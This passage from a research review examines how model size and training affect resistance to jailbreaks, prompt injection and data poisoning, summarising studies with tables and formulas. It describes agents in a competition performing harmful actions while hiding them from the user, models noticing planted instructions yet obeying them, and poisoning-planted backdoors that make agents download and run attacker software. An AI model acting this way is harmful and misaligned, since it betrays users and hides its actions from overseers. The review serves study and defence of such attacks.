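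Some of the models that resisted elaborate attacks did so because they did not understand them. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of direct requests but to only 1% of those made through a multi-turn attack. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant the replies were to the attacker's goal, and the model families that best resisted complex attacks scored lowest. Small models also resisted requests in less common languages, mainly because they understood those languages poorly.

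Successful attacks on weak models may produce little of use. One TinyLlama model answered a request for violent advice by repeating a generic phrase. An attack success rate that counts this as a full success overstates the danger.

Size had almost no correlation with average attack success (+0.11, adjusted p = 0.51), but individual attacks showed opposing trends. Success rose with size for AutoDAN (+0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50), two attacks built from long, readable text. Larger models understand such text better, although SimpleAdaptive also adds an optimised suffix. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, complied with direct requests much less often (−0.71), but the multi-turn attack succeeded against them more often (+0.54).

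Alibaba's Qwen3 models show how much the relationship between model size and jailbreak resistance depends on the attack. The researchers added two bigger models for comparison, including the largest of the Qwen3 models.

| Qwen3 model | Direct request | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36% | 49% | 41% | 45% |
| 1.7B | 24% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 4B | 23% | 49% | 70% | 41% |
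| 14B | 20% | 10% | 96% | 41% |

Larger Qwen3 models appeared safer than smaller ones when tested with direct requests, but less safe when tested with SimpleAdaptive. The 1.7B model did worst against AutoDAN, as in the invented example.

Models of the same size behaved very differently depending on their training. A version of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model fine-tuned on example answers complied with 19% of direct requests, while a version with an additional stage of preference training complied with 46%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusing. Training also differed in other ways across the 59 models, so the near-zero correlation with size does not mean that enlarging a model without changing its training would have no effect.

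### Robustness with and without safety training

Howe and colleagues came closer to that experiment with the Pythia classifiers described earlier. They made these from base models by replacing the layer that scores the next token with one that chooses a category, and the resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. None of the classifiers had safety training. The benefit of size depended on the task, and results were no more consistent for the Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

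The result was different for Qwen2.5 chat models, which Alibaba had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their resistance to suffix attacks rose with every increase in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Any bias in this comparison probably favours the smallest model. The comparison covers only requests that a model refused before the attack, and the smallest model refused just over half of the harmful requests, probably the most obvious ones.

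To find out why safety training might help larger models more, the researchers adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for every model size.

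Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more compute. The compute needed to train on each example rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have to learn from a tenth as many examples to use the same total compute. Models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

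Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. The researchers had trained the models against strings at the end of the input, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models retained most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Strings at the beginning got past models of every size.

### The balance between attack and defence

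Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the relationship is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = C D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attack compute, $D$ the compute spent on adversarial training, $s$ the slope of the line and $C$ a constant for each model. At a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double spending each time the defender did. The measured slope was below 1 for every model size.

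Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. If the defender quadruples its compute, the attacker only has to double its own ($4^{0.5} = 2$) to maintain a 2% success rate. If both sides quadruple their compute, the attacker has twice as much as it needs, so the success rate rises above 2%.

Larger models improve the defender's position by raising $C$. If the defender also switched to a larger model for which $C$ was three times as high, the attacker would need $3 \times 2 = 6$ times as much compute, more than the fourfold increase in compute for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues say that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But the calculation leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model. The chart also comes from spam detection, where right and wrong answers are far easier to define than for a chatbot.

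### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can also use better models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The 29 targets included open models and leading closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers removed the refusal training from 22 open models so they would act as attackers. Each attacker tried up to four automated methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and only the best method's result counted.

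An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects. Success correlated most closely with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, including psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a good attacker needs some of the same skills as a persuasive person, though they have not shown that those skills cause success.

For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was high when the attacker was much more capable than the target and fell quickly once the target was ahead. The researchers define the capability gap as

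$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. They then fit the attack success rate with

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\delta + b$$

The median values across targets, leaving out the Llama models that fit badly, are $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$.

To forecast human attackers' success rates, they assume a person scores 89.8% on the exam. Against a model that scores 95%, the gap is $2.18 - 2.94 = -0.77$ after rounding. The right-hand side of the second equation is then $1.73 \times (-0.77) - 0.79 = -2.12$, which converts to a success rate of 11%. The same calculation gives the other predictions below.

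| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

These predictions apply to a person who behaves like the automated attackers. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, real attackers reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. They can also keep trying for days. A better attack method would also shift the curve. Every attacker did better on a second set of 50 requests, all unambiguously harmful, but the curves kept their shape.

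Three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not follow the pattern and resisted even much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues think that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, so that it rejected even some harmless requests, and that Meta had put Llama 3 8B through adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the pattern. Heavy safety training can therefore protect a model from a more capable attacker, but it sometimes makes the model less useful.

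The curve depends on capability rather than parameter count. If a small model from 2026 gets the same exam score as a much larger one from 2023, the formula predicts the same resistance for both.

### Fixed templates on models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested a much wider range of model sizes than Wang and colleagues did. Pal sent each of 12 models 400 harmful requests, first undisguised and then inside published jailbreak templates. Another model judged the replies, and one person checked a tenth of them. The last column below subtracts every reply that was neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, in case the judge wrongly counted them all as successes.

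| Model | Direct request | With template | With template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

When unclear replies are excluded, the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models are level, and almost all of the improvement comes between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The decline looks smooth only when those replies are included. The testing conditions also change between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Pal ran the small models on a single graphics card with their weights rounded to 4 bits, and reached the large ones through commercial services that choose their own sampling settings and may filter requests. Rounding probably doesn't explain the drop, since it slightly improved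 resistance when Wang and colleagues tested it on small Qwen2.5 models. The other differences could account for part of it.

Two models also depart from the size trend. Template attacks succeeded 25% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. That is less than half the rate for the 3B Llama. They succeeded 41% of the time against Mixtral, a mixture of experts with 47 billion parameters. This may be because Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, but it could also be because it is the oldest model in the test. DeepSeek-V3, another mixture of experts, was among the most resistant models, at 12%.

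Jailbreak success rates depend heavily on the templates used. Wang and colleagues tested several of the same models with human-written templates and got much lower success rates on the smallest ones.

| Model | Direct, Wang and colleagues | Direct, Pal | Template, Wang and colleagues | Template, Pal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13% | 12% | 15% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 16% | 7% | 66% |
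| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 11% | 17% | 54% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20% | 5% | 28% | 25% |

Template attacks succeed more often on the larger Llama model in one study and on the smaller one in the other. The studies used different requests and judges, but judging alone cannot explain the opposite results, because attacks on Llama-3.2-1B would still have a 41% success rate in Pal's test without the unclear replies. The choice of templates is a more likely cause. Some may be too long or complicated for a very small model to follow, while others work on almost any model.

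### Why the studies disagree

The conflicting results make more sense in light of what each study held fixed.

| Study | Attack | Safety training | Size range | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, classifiers | Same method at every size | None | 7.6M–11.6B | Depends on the task |
| Howe and colleagues, chat models | Same method at every size | One developer's | 0.5B–14B | Larger models resist more |
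| Wang and colleagues | Same 12 attacks | Differs by developer | 135M–5B | Almost none on average |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Attackers of many abilities | Differs by developer | Small open models to leading closed ones | More capable targets resist a given attacker more |
| Pal | Same templates | Differs by model family | 0.5B–671B | Larger models resist more in two families |

As very small models grow, they get better at recognising what is harmful and at understanding the attacker's instructions. The two effects can cancel out, which fits the near-zero correlation. Models above several billion parameters can already understand most attacks, so further growth helps the attacker less. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, its improved ability to recognise disguised requests can then have the larger effect. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by giving one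 developer's models the same safety training across the whole size range.

Some results don't fit a steady trend. According to Pal, the benchmark HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *JailBound* (2026), which used software to refine its attacks, found that the most vulnerable model in each of three families was mid-sized: Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and a 12B Gemma model. Studies of a few similarly sized models, such as the seven tested by Niloy and Rahaman, are too small to determine how size affects robustness.

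Earlier evidence was even more limited. As Howe and colleagues recount, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were generally somewhat harder for people to attack, but they compared only three sizes. In 2024, Anil and colleagues described an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model behaving badly. It often worked better on larger models with longer context windows. Larger models may be better at learning from examples in a prompt, but the length of the prompt could also explain the result. The models of that time have also long been replaced.

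### Reasoning before answering

Extra reasoning gives a model time to detect that a request breaks its rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. In many of their tests, the success rate of attacks fell toward zero without any adversarial training for those tasks, though there were important exceptions.

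Extra reasoning appears to do little to prevent jailbreaks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. With more reasoning, the models became much better at ignoring instructions hidden in documents and at protecting a secret in their own instructions, but their responses to harmful requests changed little. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every setting. Wu and colleagues suggest that many harmful requests are ambiguous, so a model can think about them at length without reaching a clearer decision. In the tests where reasoning helped, the prompt had told the model exactly what to protect or ignore.

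Models that are already robust may gain more from reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles something from training, because the model can then recognise the input and apply its rules. If so, reasoning adds to safety training but cannot replace it.

Longer reasoning can also do harm if users can read it, since the reasoning itself may contain what the final answer withholds. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

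$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20–40% as the reasoning grew longer. Companies that hide their models' reasoning avoid much of this problem, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning.

### Expert attacks on the leading models

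Tests by skilled people give the best evidence on the most capable models, although developers rarely disclose how large those models are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes and more than seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests and across long exchanges, and has found one in every model it has tested.

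Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as classifiers and additional training. In a public attack competition, more capable models resisted slightly better, but a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). General capability also cannot explain why jailbreaking a single model took roughly five hours for requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful subjects.

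This relationship is much weaker than the one Panfilov and colleagues found, in which target capability explained 83% of the variation after they excluded the four early Llama models. Their targets ranged from very weak to very strong, while a competition among leading models covers a narrower range, which lowers $R^2$. Human competitors can also adapt in ways that the automated attackers could not.

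Companies' models still differed widely in their resistance to jailbreaks in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published that July by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of their attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no universal jailbreak for either of those two models below an estimated $14,000.

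Surviving those attacks did not make either model secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

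A newer version of a model can also be more vulnerable to one kind of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges considered the reply harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 7.6% on Fable 5.1 and 3.0% on Opus 4.8. An automated search that adapted to the replies succeeded in 5–9% of attempts on all three models, so the models' ranking depends on whether the attacker can try again.

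Davies found open models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, because an attacker can change an open model's parameters directly as well as prompt it. Small models are often released openly so that people can run them on their own devices, but being larger does not protect a model from this kind of attack. Panfilov and colleagues created attackers by removing refusal training from models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters.

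## Planted instructions and poisoned training data

A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection is an instruction that someone else hides in a web page, email or file, and that the model follows while working for an unsuspecting user. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips harmful examples into the text a developer will train on. Refusal training does not directly address either attack. A planted instruction can ask for something as ordinary as marking an email as read, which hurts the user only if the email contains something important, such as a deadline, and a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular phrase triggers the harmful behavior.

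### Skill at following instructions

A model receives the user's request and the material it has to read as one stream of text. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains the sentence "forward this to everyone", the model has to recognise that sentence as part of the email and not an order from the user. Very weak models don't follow such planted instructions because they can't carry them out. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports that in tests from 2022, GPT-2 wrote something related to a planted instruction but did not follow it. Among the larger models of that time, attacks succeeded more often as size grew, although OpenAI's small Babbage model was more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

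*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that the same problem should affect current models, because better tool use, closer attention to instructions and stronger reasoning all make a planted instruction easier to carry out. The paper tested only Qwen2.5-7B, so its claim about larger models is an untested prediction. It also doesn't consider that a more capable model may be better at noticing where an instruction came from.

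However, noticing a planted command may not be enough for a model to resist it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same commands, sometimes as requests to execute and sometimes as text to summarise. A simple classifier could tell the two cases apart from the models' internal activations, scoring about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet both models still obeyed many planted commands. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate set of attacks on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model.

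| Model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The 7B Qwen model was the most vulnerable, but the difference between it and the 14B model could be chance, and the 14B model ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The smaller models' lower rates partly reflect weaker general ability, since the 0.5B model also failed a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Dividing attack success by ordinary accuracy gives 43%, 41%, 37%, 47% and 43% for the five Qwen models, which shows no trend with size. This adjustment is crude, but the gap between the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama doesn't depend on it and can't be explained by size.

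Larger models are better at detecting planted instructions when that is their only task. *PromptArmor* (2025) used Qwen3 models as filters that inspect material before another model acts on it. The 0.6B model could not be both secure and useful. The 8B model missed 27% of attacks without reasoning and 16% with it, and the 32B model came close to the best possible result with or without reasoning. But models that detect an attack while doing another task do not always resist it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested planted instructions from real web pages, some models warned about the instruction and then followed it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that larger models were better at spotting irrelevant text but worse at recovering when a short piece of it appeared in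 their own reasoning.

The web-page study also found that how software presented a page to the model mattered more than model size alone. Attacks worked much more often when the software converted the page to plain text, probably because many of the instructions were in parts of the page that visitors never see. When models received the page's raw code, attacks often failed only because the model produced no usable output.

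### Models that rank documents

A search engine can use a language model to rank the pages it finds by relevance, which gives page owners a reason to plant instructions in their pages. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended an earlier study that had found larger models more vulnerable. They tested two kinds of planted text, one telling the model outright to choose the document and the other redefining what counts as relevant. The table shows how often a model switched to a document it had rejected in favour of another, once the planted text was added to the end of the rejected document.

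| Model | Told to choose the document | Given a new definition of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 16% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% |

Larger models were easier to manipulate in most settings, but the Qwen3 results are too erratic to support a general rule. The smallest Qwen3 model was among the easiest to manipulate. With the new definition of relevance, the attack's success rate fell from 75% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3% at 1.7 billion, then rose from 8% at 8 billion to 98% at 14 billion.

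Gemma-3-1B resisted because it could hardly rank documents even without an attack. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.23 when not attacked, while a plain keyword search scored 0.51. Yin and colleagues tested a worst case by planting text in all the irrelevant documents among the candidates, whereas a real attacker would control only a few. Averaged over the attacks, Qwen3-32B's ranking quality fell from 0.72 to 0.24 and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.55 to 0.25, so the larger model lost its entire advantage over the smaller one.

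Two Google models, Flan-T5 with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, are an exception. Attacks succeeded against them only about 3% of the time, and both ranked documents well (0.66 and 0.69). Yin and colleagues credit their design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the other models, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters was about as vulnerable as a dense 32-billion-parameter model (85% and 84% on average), so having few active parameters did not protect it.

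### Tests on agents

Planted instructions matter most for agents, which can send messages, edit files and run programs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, in situations such as sorting email, reviewing code and operating a booking website. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

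The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often models did harm, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model also hid the harmful action. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Over repeated attempts, attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

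Developers have not published the sizes of most of these models, so Dziemian and colleagues compared robustness with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 is not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant. The developer mattered more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were all relatively robust. Within Anthropic's family, robustness rose with capability, from Haiku 4.5 (1.3% attack success) to Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Opus 4.5.

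The test was harsher than most real attacks because attackers knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Several of the developers helped design the scenarios, and most models ran without extended reasoning, while Gemini ran with it. Still, uneven effort by the participants is unlikely to explain the ranking. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model, and those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on the open Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

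*INFUSE*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), tested 19 models, including several open models of known size. The models worked as agents on long command-line tasks, such as fixing software or deploying a system, with instructions planted in the files and messages they came across. A language model judged whether each attack had changed what the agent did, and software separately checked for traces such as stolen files.

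| Family | Model | Attack success, judged by a model | Attack success, checked by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama | 3.1-8B | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% |

The larger model was safer in two families and less safe in the third by both scoring methods. Across models, attack success correlated only weakly with general ability (−0.28). Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a required step of the job and carried it out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94% of the attacked runs. *Silent Egress* predicts this weakness. The later GPT-5.4 completed almost as many tasks, but attacks succeeded in only 12.6% of its runs, or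 19.6% according to the software check.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. The surrounding software also had a large effect. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding agents, only 22% worked again. On a set of especially effective attacks, an explicit warning in the prompt cut the average success rate across five models from 58% to 14%, a much larger change than any difference between model sizes in the table.

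### Learning from each bad example

A larger model may learn more from each poisoned example, but researchers can test this fairly only by training models of every size on the same data. The share of poisoned data needed to affect a model may also rise or fall with its size, and that share depends on how much clean text the model sees. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, they would have to plant more documents for each new generation of models.

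In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On 13 kinds of task absent from the training data, the 3-billion model misread negative texts about Bond more than twice as often as the smallest model. The 11-billion model did no worse because the 3-billion model was already wrong nearly every time. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

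A second attack in the same paper had the opposite relationship with model size. It was designed to make the models produce useless output on any task that mentioned the trigger phrase. Performance dropped by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25.0 in the largest.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, with 24 open models from eight families and between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were bad. Depending on the experiment, the bad examples answered harmful requests, expressed hostility to Joe Biden, or contained insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the behaviour each model had picked up, $S$, and fitted

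$$S = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and a separate starting level $\alpha_s$ for each family, while also adjusting for the share of bad data. After five passes through the data, the slope $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for insecure code (p = 0.13). If the logarithm is natural, the first figure means that a model with ten times the parameters scores about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

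The simplest explanation is that larger models generally learn more from each example, good or bad. Bowen and colleagues also say that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. The scores may exaggerate the effect, though, because answers to harmful requests scored higher if they were specific and convincing. A capable model could therefore gain more points than a weak one after losing the same amount of caution.

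Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger models less affected. The estimated probability that this reversal is real was at least 96% for harmful answers and political bias, but only 64% for insecure code. The reversal may have occurred because the 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) could be responsible, but they did not test this.

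### The near-constant number of documents

None of these experiments increased the amount of clean data with model size, as developers do in practice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did so in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase. They repeated every combination three times.

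At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest models also made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. As a share of the training text for a model with $N$ parameters, that is

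$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

which falls in exact proportion as the model grows. The last column of the table shows what an attacker would have needed if success had required a fixed 0.1% of the data, the share that an earlier study used.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
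| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text added through a web page's comment form has only about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, though automated software could do this.

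The "near-constant" finding is imprecise because Souly and colleagues tested no document counts between 100 and 250. The number needed could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between model sizes without their noticing. The result also does not show that larger models learn more from each document. If they do, the advantage was either too small to see or cancelled by the extra clean text they were trained on.

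The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

### More complex behaviour and larger models

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the planted behaviour would survive post-training. In a side experiment, they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, and found that further training on clean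 text slowly weakened it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues examined both questions by poisoning only the pretraining text of three models, then using clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's website. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts worked when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

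| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in file names | Rare string planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The behaviour survived post-training and grew much stronger with model size. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4B models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the result is about how much a model learns from each example and does not contradict the constant number of poisoned documents. The dose was also far larger, since 0.1% of the training data is 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The attack still worked some of the time on the 4B model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to their 420,000.

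Model size may matter in some of these experiments and not in others because the planted behaviours require different amounts of skill. Writing gibberish takes none, and larger models were no more vulnerable to it in Souly and colleagues' experiment or to the similar attack that Wan and colleagues tried. Larger models mostly picked up more of the planted behaviour when it took some skill, such as attaching an opinion to a name, answering harmful requests or running the right command. This explanation rests on a handful of experiments. The stage of training also complicates it, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoned text changes during training.

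Hu and colleagues trained models smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest, so their experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but they poisoned only the fine-tuning data, and at shares of 0.5% or more. Applying the 250-document figure to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is therefore an extrapolation, though the number stayed roughly constant over a 20-fold range of sizes, which gives no reason to expect that a larger training set would protect such a model.

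## Whether distillation passes on knowledge, errors and overconfidence

Many small models are trained partly by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the running cost, but it can also copy the teacher's mistakes. In the best-controlled experiment, which used particle-physics classifiers, students copied errors from their teachers but lost more errors than they gained. The evidence on language models is less complete.

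### Training on probabilities and training on text

The fuller method uses the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a loss that, in simplified form, is

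$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_S(x) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{v} p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$$

Here $x$ is the token that comes next in the text, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the teacher. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary pretraining, and with $\lambda = 1$ the student learns only from the teacher.

Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens and the next one should name the capital of Australia.

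| Token | Teacher | Student | Student minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Sydney | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Melbourne | 10% | 10% | 0 |

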